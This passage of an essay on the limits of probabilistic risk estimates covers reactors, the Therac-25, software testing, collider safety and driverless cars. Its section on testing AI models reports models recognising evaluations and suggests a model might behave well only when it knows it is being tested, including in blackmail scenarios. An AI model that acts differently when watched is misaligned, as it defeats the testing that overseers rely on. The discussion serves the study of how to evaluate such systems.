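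On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid. According to the *Accident Review* by TEPCO, which ran the plant, the generators started automatically and the emergency cooling worked. About 46 minutes later a tsunami flooded the generators and the pumps that supplied cooling seawater, leaving only one generator working.

The reliability of the generators had almost nothing to do with the risk. If each had been half as likely to fail, Raju's figure would have fallen about 4,000-fold, but the wave would still have disabled them. The risk depended mainly on how often a wave that high reaches the site. If that happened once in 1,000 years, for example, the naive calculation would be too low by a factor of nearly 100 million.

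Nobody claimed that 10⁻¹¹ was the plant's real risk, and proper reactor analyses allow for some common causes of failure. Lewis and colleagues had already listed tsunamis as a common cause in 1978, and Japanese researchers had been working since 2004 on ways to include them in risk analysis. Rae and colleagues note that the plant's defences were designed for a wave of 5.7 metres, although modelling had suggested that 15.7 metres was credible. The wave that hit the plant was about 14 metres high. TEPCO has since built its own risk model. Souma, Imai and colleagues, who work for the company, say its purpose is to find a plant's vulnerabilities.

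The most common flaw that Rae and colleagues have met in probability calculations is treating events as independent when they are not. The lowest estimate they have found was a 10⁻⁷² chance that a mechanical containment system would fail when needed. The analysts had assumed that the twelve bolts holding it would fail independently, which gives 10⁻⁷² if each bolt fails one time in a million. The same kind of multiplication could explain General Electric's estimate of 1 in 400 trillion for a failed shutdown. The chance that the whole argument is wrong exceeds the calculated risk well before estimates get this small.

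Rae and colleagues nevertheless class false independence as "valid but inaccurate", a category for flaws that are unlikely to dominate a result. Their example suggests that this is too lenient, at least when an analysis multiplies the failure probabilities of several safeguards.

Wrongly assuming that parts fail independently can make a risk estimate far too low if an accident requires all of them to fail, or somewhat too high if one failure is enough. Suppose three parts each fail 1 time in 100. If all three must fail, independence gives an accident probability of one in a million and complete dependence gives 1 in 100, so the estimate may be 10,000 times too low. If any one failure is enough, independence gives about 3 in 100 and complete dependence gives 1 in 100, so the estimate is at most three times too high.

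If failures were independent, engineers would also get more warnings. In the example where all three parts must fail, for every accident there would be about 99 near misses in which a given pair failed but the third part worked. Lewis and colleagues valued the chance to learn from such events, but saw that a common cause can remove it by disabling everything at once. They thought the main protection had to come from addressing the initiating events, such as fires, earthquakes and floods.

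### Borrowed and guessed inputs

A new machine has no failure records, so analysts borrow rates from similar equipment or ask experts. Borrowing is often reasonable. Lewis and colleagues thought Rasmussen's team was right to use data from outside the nuclear industry, because the nuclear data alone were too thin. But where data on human error were weak, or the trees too hard to draw in enough detail, the team seemed to have let experts supply a number "so as to complete the full evaluation". The team also did not clearly distinguish measured probabilities from judgements.

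A guess of risk can be too high, as the early Apollo analysts' was, or far too low, as it was for the makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. The X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times stronger, and equipment on a rotating turntable converted the beam to X-rays and spread them. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a massive overdose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied mostly on software.

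In March 1983 AECL analysed the safety of the Therac-25 with a fault tree. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the tree gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ for "Computer selects wrong mode". AECL justified neither number. The analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and explicitly excluded any that remained. The two figures therefore seem to cover only faulty hardware and random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise, though the labels on the boxes don't indicate this. The box for wrong energy fed into an OR gate, so its 10⁻¹¹ added practically nothing to the probability calculated there.

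Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and some of them died. The physicist at the first hospital estimated that the patient there had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment.

After the second accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch that sensed the turntable's position, although it couldn't reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch system and claimed that this improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000-fold. Four more overdoses followed. Leveson and Turner suspect that AECL had multiplied the switch's failure probability by those of other interlocks. That calculation might have been correct for the switch, but the cause was probably in the software.

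A model's arithmetic can make a guess look like a measurement. Raju objects to reactor vendors who state core damage frequencies to two decimal places. The audience may also hear a number without its conditions. Rae and colleagues imagine an analyst who reports a risk of one in 100 million per year "if the estimated failure rates hold and the model is correct".

### Errors that are not wear

Failure rates suit parts that break more or less at random. An engineer can count the failures among many similar pumps and expect about the same proportion next year. A design error, however, is present in every copy of the design and causes trouble whenever the right conditions arise.

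In an appendix about the Browns Ferry fire, the Reactor Safety Study based a probability on a single observed failure time. The last four working pressure relief valves had failed after five and a half hours. The study treated this as the average time to a random failure and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. But its formula puts 63% of failures before the average for any equipment, so the result contained no information about these valves. The failure also wasn't random, because the valves ran on compressed air and frequent use had emptied their shared tank. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that gets 250 miles from a full tank has a 15% chance of getting 500 from the next one.

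It is easy to make the same mistake with software. Some of the Therac-25 overdoses happened only when the operator acted within a very narrow window of time, and the machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident. An analyst could still define a failure rate as how often operators acted within that window. But the rate would depend on the operators' habits as much as on the program, and it could change whenever those habits did.

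The risk from software could also change with the surrounding hardware. The Therac-20 had one of the same software errors as the Therac-25, but its hardware interlocks prevented any injuries. An analyst who used the Therac-20's accident record would have concluded that the software was safe. Leveson and Turner argue that safety is a property of the system in which software runs, so a program with a good record can be dangerous in a new machine.

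They add that coding errors like these are unusual. In most software-related accidents, the program does what its designers asked for, but they asked for the wrong thing or overlooked a situation, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX. Rae and colleagues also cite the failed launch of the Ariane 501 rocket and the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Every component behaved as specified, so even perfectly accurate component failure rates would not have revealed the danger.

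Leaving software out of the analysis counts its errors as zero, which makes the estimate too low. Including it requires an error rate that may have no basis, so the estimate can be too high or too low. AECL tried both with the Therac-25. Its later analysis, described in Leveson and Turner's sidebar *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, used a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for every software event, based on the machine's past performance. Leveson and Turner compare this to giving every possible fault in a car the same failure rate. AECL admitted in its report that many of its results depended on the rate it had chosen.

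The later analysis was still useful because the trees showed which single failures and combinations of failures could hurt a patient. A consultant who read the code controlling beam scanning and energy selection found no errors that would cause an overdose, but couldn't be confident that there were none. AECL therefore added interlocks that worked independently of the computer. Such protection may be getting rarer. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective thirty years later, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

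### Working backwards from a target

When an analysis has to show that a risk is below a limit, the analysts know which answer they need before they start. Suppose the result is the product of four uncertain inputs, and a reasonable person could set each one up to three times higher or lower than its middle value. An analyst who picks the lowest value every time gets a result 81 times lower than the middle values would give, and can defend every choice. An honest analyst who rechecks the inputs when the result is over the limit, and stops once it is under, will also drift toward low values.

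Rae and colleagues list results that exactly meet an external target as a sign of a contrived analysis, one of the flaws they say make an analysis invalid. Raju cites a possible early case from 1966, when General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million per year, reasoning that each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years. The experts polled by the AEC in 1957 had given the same figure. Three round numbers that multiply to the expected answer add little support for it, though they don't show that the company chose its inputs to get that answer.

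A result just inside a limit can also have an innocent explanation. Engineers add safeguards until a design passes, then stop because more would cost money. Even so, the risk estimates for approved designs will tend to be too low. If ten designs have a true risk exactly at the limit and the analysts' errors are random, about half the estimates will fall below the limit. A regulator who relies on the estimates will approve those designs, and every one will be riskier than its estimate.

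An analysis can still produce an unexpected answer. The draft of the Reactor Safety Study, for example, contradicted the one-in-a-million probability that regulators had long assumed.

### What pushes estimates up

Rae and colleagues support their warning about targets with a phrase from the Lewis report, "a pervasive regulatory influence in the choice of uncertain parameters". Lewis and colleagues used the phrase to describe the opposite problem, a habit of choosing cautious values that might have made the study's estimate too high.

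Cautious values compound, as they did in the early Apollo estimates, and errors that overstate risk may also meet less resistance. Rasmussen's team "smoothed" its results by adding to each category of accident 10% of the probability of the neighboring categories. For the rarest categories, this addition was far larger than the original probability, though the effect on the total was modest. Lewis and colleagues called the procedure "plain wrong" and remarked that it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

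An assumption can also look cautious when it isn't. For example, reactor designers planned for the largest pipe break and paid too little attention to small leaks.

The way an analysis treats human behaviour can make its risk estimate too low or too high. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that plant studies assumed fewer mistakes by workers than experience showed, which would make the risk look too low. The Reactor Safety Study, by contrast, gave no credit for the kind of improvisation that saved Browns Ferry, and Lewis and colleagues doubted that anyone could quantify this ability to adapt. Improvisation probably helps less with a new system, because its operators have had little time to learn how it behaves.

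There is no reason to expect overestimates and underestimates of risk to cancel out. Overestimates are easier to discover, because a few successes can be enough to contradict them. But if a machine's real risk is 1 in 1,000 per year and its analysts estimate one in a million, it will probably run for decades before anything contradicts the estimate.

### Would leaving out the numbers help?

Rae and colleagues think that many of these flaws are just as common in assessments without numbers. The Therac-25 case supports this. One operator testified that she had learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. In February 1986, AECL wrote to a hospital that an overdose there was impossible, and it told another hospital the same a month later. Both hospitals had already overdosed a patient. "Impossible" is a stronger claim than a probability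 of 10⁻¹¹, and it gives a reviewer less to check.

| Problem | In judgement without numbers | As operating experience grows |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted failures | Just as serious | Shrinks, but nobody knows when the list is complete |
| False independence | "We have three backups" misleads in the same way, but without a tiny product | Shrinks slowly, because shared failures are rare |
| Borrowed or guessed inputs | Present, but easier to recognise as opinion | Shrinks as counts replace guesses |
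| Design and software errors | Just as serious | Shrinks until somebody changes the system or its use |
| Working backwards | The same pressure, with no calculation to inspect | Remains, though good records leave less room for choice |

Experience helps only with conditions that a system has already met. Fukushima's operators had decades of records on their generators, which were good evidence of how often a diesel engine fails to start but held no information about a 14-metre wave. South Texas was an established type of reactor when a new fuel design introduced a new way for it to fail. Software can change faster than a nuclear plant, and after an update, some of the recorded operating hours come from an older version of the program.

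## How low a risk can testing and argument support?

A machine that passes 1,000 tests in a row might never fail, or it might fail once in every 2,000 uses. A clean record can rule out only failure rates high enough that the machine would probably have failed at least once during the tests.

### The 3/N rule

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others. The chance that all N trials succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−pN) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pN is about 3, which means p is about 3/N. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. N trials without a failure therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/N.

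For example, the 24 safe Shuttle flights before Challenger could support at most a claim that the risk was below about 1 in 8 per flight. If one of the N trials fails, the limit rises from about 3/N to about 4.7/N.

A machine would have to run without failure for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, to support civil aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

Testing many copies of a program at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough to make the test practical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. If the software failed at exactly that rate, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

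Some systems allow much faster tests. If a system must respond only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait with a single copy is 16 days. For a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second, the average wait is over a million years.

Fixing faults as they appear has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, between the 40th and 130th failures in tests of a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can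 also introduce a new fault.

### Can other evidence fill the gap?

Engineers have other reasons to trust a product, and Littlewood and Strigini examined whether these could make up the difference.

One source of evidence is the developer's record. If all n earlier products built with the same method met their targets, and nobody knows anything else about the method, the chance that the next product will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, and the remaining 8% is a lot for a product that might kill people. The 92% is also generous, because nobody could have confirmed that the earlier products met such strict targets.

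Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification. But if the proof contains a mistake, the program's failure rate could be anywhere from very low to very high. Even a correct proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

Developers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. This has the same problem as the backup generators, because different programmers make similar mistakes in handling difficult inputs. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) cites an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than if their failures had been independent.

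Testers also cannot easily confirm that versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, a given pair would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the pair really fails together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers could easily conclude that the system was 1,000 times safer than it is.

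Butler and Finelli thought engineers could either relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach or give up on measuring whether a product meets it, and they liked neither option. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the obstacle was a shortage of evidence, which better statistics could not overcome. Even if engineers built a product that met the requirement, they wouldn't know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

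Littlewood and Strigini more practically suggested designing the surrounding system so that no piece of software has to be that reliable. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, analysts were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs more protection than this has to get it from separate safeguards.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought their message still held after 20 years. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but more of the doubt was then about whether the simulator and the program that judges the test results were correct. They also noted that they had never named a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The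 protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail at most once in a billion demands, one hundredth of the rate allowed for the Sizewell B plant two decades earlier.

### A bound that includes doubt

Since nobody can test for such rates directly, a claim to have reached one rests on an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how to include this possibility in the number. The chance that the system fails the next time it has to work is at most:

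(confidence in the claim × claimed rate) + (doubt × highest rate if the claim is wrong)

In one example, assessors are 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion demands. They are sure that, if this claim is wrong, the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The overall probability of failure on a demand is then at most (0.99 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.01 × 10⁻³), or about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times higher than the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

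| Confidence in the claim | Claimed rate | Highest rate if the claim is wrong | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99% | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 99% | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 99% | 1 in a billion | Certain failure | 1 in 100 |

Improving the claimed rate a thousandfold, to 10⁻¹², lowers the bound by about 0.01%. An engineer who wants a lower bound should look for mistakes in the argument, or add a backup that limits how often the system can fail if the argument is wrong.

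The result is a cautious upper limit, and the true failure rate may be far lower. Bishop and colleagues think safety claims are usually not dangerously wrong, though they mention Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX as exceptions. They want companies and regulators to study how often such claims have failed, and how badly. Without that record, the 99% and 1 in 1,000 figures are also judgements.

### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

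Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had used the same formula for catastrophes that have never happened. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

If a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe (X) if the report's argument is sound (A). Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

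"Probing the Improbable" argues that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in a scientific argument is, if anything, optimistic. One statistical study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, despite strong reasons to be careful. Physicists probably make fewer arithmetic errors, but they can also leave something out of a model. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored reactions involving one form of lithium.

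Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) might create "strange matter" that would turn the whole planet into more strange matter. A 1999 analysis put the probability below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation, partly because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. The argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it contained a mistake.

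In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if most planets like ours had been destroyed, anyone around to ask the question would be living on one that survived. They corrected for this and still put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year.

The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was black holes. CERN's physicists published no probability of disaster, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance that a physicist has made a mistake is far greater than that.

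Ord and colleagues reasoned that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, the chance of it killing all 6.5 billion people then alive had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They didn't think anyone had justified a figure that low, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final.

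### The trouble with the fallback figure

The overall risk depends largely on the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what that probability is. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, a 1 in 10 probability of disaster given a flaw makes the overall risk 1 in 100,000, while a probability of 1 in a million makes it 1 in 10 billion. Either figure would be spurious if published as the risk from the collider.

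A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. RHIC's safety argument had a gap, and the repaired version gave an even lower upper limit on the risk. Most errors in a paper probably have nothing to do with whether the Earth is in danger, so retraction rates are a poor guide to how often a flaw would matter. People can look up what happened when safety claims about aircraft or reactors failed, but there is no such record for claims about the safety of a planet.

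Critics of Ord and colleagues can reasonably conclude from this objection that nobody knows the risk, but it doesn't support the original figure of 10⁻⁴⁰. A physicist who gives that figure also relies on a fallback figure, because the formula gives 10⁻⁴⁰ only if disaster is practically impossible even when the argument is wrong.

Ord and colleagues answer some other objections. An estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall, so extra doubt can raise it much more than lower it. Even if there were a 90% chance that their own argument is wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in 10 million. Tiny probabilities can be reliable when they are calculated from a mechanism that everyone understands, as in a lottery.

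A more serious worry is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel. This reply is convincing for pencils but less helpful for a new experiment, where people disagree about whether a mechanism is plausible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection to worrying about AI and replies that the probabilities claimed for AI risk are far from tiny. That reply helps only if those probabilities have some support.

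The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. The black-hole analysis that Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings had three layers:

1. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would decay almost at once.
2. If they didn't decay, cosmic rays would be making them too. Those could pass through the Earth harmlessly only by losing their electric charge quickly, which current physics makes unlikely.
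3. If that were wrong as well, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars such as white dwarfs, yet astronomers observe old ones.

As with the two backup generators, how much a second argument helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first's. If each argument has a 1% chance of being wrong and a tenth of the errors come from a shared source, such as a physical theory that both rely on, the chance that both are wrong is about 1 in 1,000, rather than the 1 in 10,000 it would be if the errors were independent.

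### How safe operation reduces the doubt

Doubt about an ordinary machine's safety shrinks as people use it without failures. If the safety claim is wrong and the machine fails often, a failure should soon appear, so each use without one makes a high failure rate less believable.

In a second example, Bishop and colleagues suppose that assessors are 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. After about 1,000 demands without an accident, the assessors can put the chance of an accident on the next demand at no more than 1 in 10,000. The same calculation gives the other rows below, assuming that the system might fail every time if the claim is wrong.

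| Demands without an accident | Upper bound on the chance of an accident next time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5 |
| 100 | About 1 in 1,200 |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 55,000 |

After N demands without a failure, the most worrying failure rate is around 1/N. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already, and a much lower one does little harm. The bound therefore falls quickly at first and then slowly approaches the claimed 1 in 100,000.

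The assessors' initial confidence still helps. If they knew only that the system had worked 1,000 times, they would put the chance of failure next time at about 1 in 1,000, ten times the bound in the table. But, as before, a stronger claim with the same 80% confidence would make no difference in early use.

This gives engineers a reason to introduce a dangerous technology in small numbers and to investigate every near miss. It also means the first users bear the most uncertain part of the risk. The method doesn't work for a disaster that would leave nobody to record it, as Tegmark and Bostrom point out about the Earth's survival.

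### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars matched that rate would take 275 million miles without a death. This is the 3/N rule with miles as the trials. At the time, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not show that the cars were safe before people started using them.

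Waymo runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

| Crashes causing | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
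| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Death | Roughly 3 (at the national rate) | Not reported separately | Too few miles to tell |

The injury figures became meaningful first because human drivers injure people often enough to provide a comparison. For deaths, Waymo states that it hasn't yet driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference. Even if its cars were exactly as deadly as the average American driver, there would be about a one in six chance that they would be involved in no more than one death over this distance. Waymo's total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

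Cars that cause so few serious injuries probably kill people less often than human drivers do. That argument is reasonable, but it isn't based on a count of deaths. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries partly because a technology could, in principle, cause mostly deaths and few serious injuries, and would then look safe if only injuries were counted.

The record also applies only to certain conditions. The comparison excludes motorways, and the cities have little snow. Quartz (2026) reports criticism that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo's totals also combine many versions of its software, so they describe the fleet's history better than they describe the latest release.

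### Testing AI models

An AI model that completes 1,000 test runs without a harmful failure could still fail 3 times in 1,000. Even if the tests closely resemble real use, a million uses could therefore produce 3,000 failures. To support a rate of one in a million, developers would need 3 million runs without a harmful failure.

They can afford that many for some tests, since running a model is much cheaper than flying an aircraft. But someone has to judge each answer correctly, and the runs have to differ from one another. In October 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude Haiku 4.5 model for behaviour such as blackmail, using many variants of three scenarios. The variants were similar, so a thousand runs of such a test would count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials.

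The tests also have to resemble real use in every way that affects the model's behaviour, and models have become good at recognising tests. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the finding an "urgent sign" that its tests needed to be more realistic. For Haiku 4.5, the company declined to publish full results from the blackmail scenarios because it didn't trust them to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

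A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In a June 2026 system card, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5's rates of test recognition were "significant, and not always verbalized". Researchers can instead look for signs of recognition inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, puts the rate at about 29% of transcripts in the main set of behavioural tests.

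According to the same summary, the clearest cases of recognition came mainly from the most extreme scenarios and from those that hinted at a test. Developers use extreme scenarios to look for the worst behaviour, so recognition may spoil the evidence they need most. If recognition were random, it would matter little. If a model recognised 29% of tests and always behaved well in those, the other 710 of 1,000 clean runs would still count, and the limit would rise only from 3 in 1,000 to about 4.

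When a model recognises a test, its results may not show how it will behave in real use, though recognition doesn't prove that it would behave worse. The formula of Bishop and colleagues shows how much this doubt can matter. Suppose developers are 95% confident that their tests represent real use (some AI safety cases attach confidence scores of this kind), and that the model would fail 1 time in 100 if they are wrong. The doubt alone then adds 0.05 × 0.01 to the probability of failure per use, or 500 expected failures in a million uses.

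More clean runs of the same tests would not reduce that figure. With an ordinary machine, each clean trial makes a high failure rate less plausible, but a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also pass these tests. Developers would need tests that the model can't tell from real use, or a way to suppress its recognition of tests, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

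Real use provides better evidence, as it did for driverless cars, if developers notice the failures. A car crash is hard to miss and American companies must report it, whereas a model's wrong or deceptive answer may go unnoticed. Developers also replace their models often, and each replacement makes the old record weaker evidence about the new model.

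## Is a rough probability better than none when there is no track record?

People usually have to decide whether to build a new machine, or pay for protection against it, before it has a track record. Tests can rule out high failure rates, but people have to rely on judgement for lower ones. They can express that judgement as a probability or decide without one.

### What such a number could mean

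Kaplan (1997) recalls in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the field's professional society once set up a committee to define "risk". After four years, the committee gave up and advised authors to explain what they meant by the word. Kaplan thinks people have argued about "probability" for centuries largely because they use the word for different things.

A probability can mean a frequency, the share of repeated trials in which something happens. A generator that fails to start once in every 100 attempts has a failure frequency of 1%. According to an essay in Mises Daily, the economist Ludwig von Mises held a strict version of this view, in which probabilities exist only where trials can be repeated. On that view, a 5% chance that a new technology causes a disaster would be neither right nor wrong, because there is no series of trials to which it could refer.

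Probability can also mean a degree of belief, which applies even to events that can't be repeated. Kaplan and Garrick explain this with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who gives an accident a probability of 5% is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 50 or lower. Kaplan and Garrick add that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probability. Real analysts fall well short of this. The ammonia teams studied the same plant and disagreed by factors of thousands.

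Kaplan and Garrick prefer to combine the two meanings in a belief about a frequency. If a new machine ran for millions of years, it would have some accident rate. The analyst doesn't know that rate, so they spread their belief over the possible values. Suppose they think it equally likely that the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000 per year. The chance of an accident next year is then the average, about 1 in 2,000. Readers given only this average can't work out the spread behind it.

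The spread around an estimate affects how much new evidence changes it. Suppose two engineers both estimate a 5% chance that a valve sticks. One has seen it stick 50 times in 1,000 trials, and the other is guessing and gives the guess about as much weight as ten trials. If the valve sticks on the next trial, the first engineer's estimate rises to 5.1% and the second's to about 14%.

It's harder to imagine millions of repetitions of something that can happen only once. For "one shot" cases, such as a mission to Mars, Kaplan uses a plain degree of belief.

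### Risk, uncertainty and ranges

Economists often describe this problem using the distinction between risk and uncertainty in Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed in a group of similar cases, and "uncertainty" for cases where they don't, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group. A champagne maker loses a fairly constant share of bottles to bursting and can treat the loss as a cost, like wages. An insurer can do much the same with fires if it covers enough buildings. A business venture unlike any before it can't be treated this way because there is no group of similar cases to put it in.

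Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty doesn't rule out giving a unique event a probability. When only a single case is at issue, Knight wrote, the distinction makes "no difference for conduct". *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* gives the example of someone who knows that an urn contains red and black balls, but not how many of each. If they have to bet on the next ball, they must act as if the chances were equal.

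Knight added that sensible people rarely treat a case as completely isolated, because good and bad luck partly cancel out over many decisions. The exception is a decision that puts a person's whole fortune or life at stake. A global catastrophe would put everyone's at stake at once, so no insurer could spread the loss.

Instead of a single value, an analyst can give a range, such as a 0.5% to 10% chance of a loss, without saying which values in between are more likely. The range can be made precise with a ticket that pays $1,000 if the loss happens. The analyst would buy it for less than $5 and sell it for more than $100, but do neither at prices in between. Dempster–Shafer theory, one of the newer theories that Kaplan lists, lets an analyst leave part of their belief uncommitted. They might assign 0.5% to "it will happen", 90% to "it won't" and the remaining 9.5% to neither, which gives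 the same range. Kaplan doesn't think the traditional theory has any deficiencies for these newer ones to fix.

A range shows uncertainty better than a single guess, but someone still has to choose its ends. Ranges also widen quickly when analysts multiply them. If an accident requires three steps, each with a probability of 10% to 50%, the accident's probability is between 0.1% and 12.5%.

### The case for writing a number down

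Critics asked Apostolakis why anyone should bother with a quantitative analysis whose results are highly uncertain. He replied that the uncertainties exist whether or not anybody does the analysis. Engineers who use older safety methods, often called "deterministic", still judge how likely failures are but don't write the probabilities down. A regulator who finds "no undue risk" also makes such a judgement, and nobody else can tell how large a risk the regulator would have considered undue.

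A choice also implies an upper or lower limit on a probability, though not an estimate of it. Someone who won't pay $1 billion to prevent a $1 trillion loss is acting as if the loss had less than a 0.1% chance, unless they have another reason, such as doubting that the measure works. *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade offs* argues that people can justify ignoring very high stakes only if the probability is near zero, and that believing it is near zero is itself an extreme position.

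Numbers also expose disagreements that words can hide. Two officials might both call a $1 trillion loss "unlikely" when one means 0.5% and the other means 10%. Preventing the loss would then be worth $5 billion to the first and $100 billion to the second.

Scott Alexander makes a broader defence in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. A guess of 5% for the chance that a computer breaks this month is more informative than a number picked at random, even if the true chance is 20%. Alexander thinks it is harder to beat ordinary intuition, but argues that made-up numbers often do, because intuition can be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. In one experiment, people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

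Alexander's best example is a puzzle about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, 1% of the women have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. Most doctors say that a woman who tests positive has about an 80% chance of having cancer, but the correct answer is 7.8%. If a doctor can't remember how common the cancer is and guesses 3%, three times too high, the calculation gives about 20%, which is wrong but much closer to the correct answer than 80% is. The doctor would have to guess about 32% for the calculation to give 80%.

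Alexander concedes that arithmetic can also go wrong where intuition wouldn't. If someone describes a large enough reward, multiplying it by a tiny made-up probability can seem to justify giving all your money to a cult. He therefore wants people to use made-up numbers as a second opinion alongside their intuition.

### The case against

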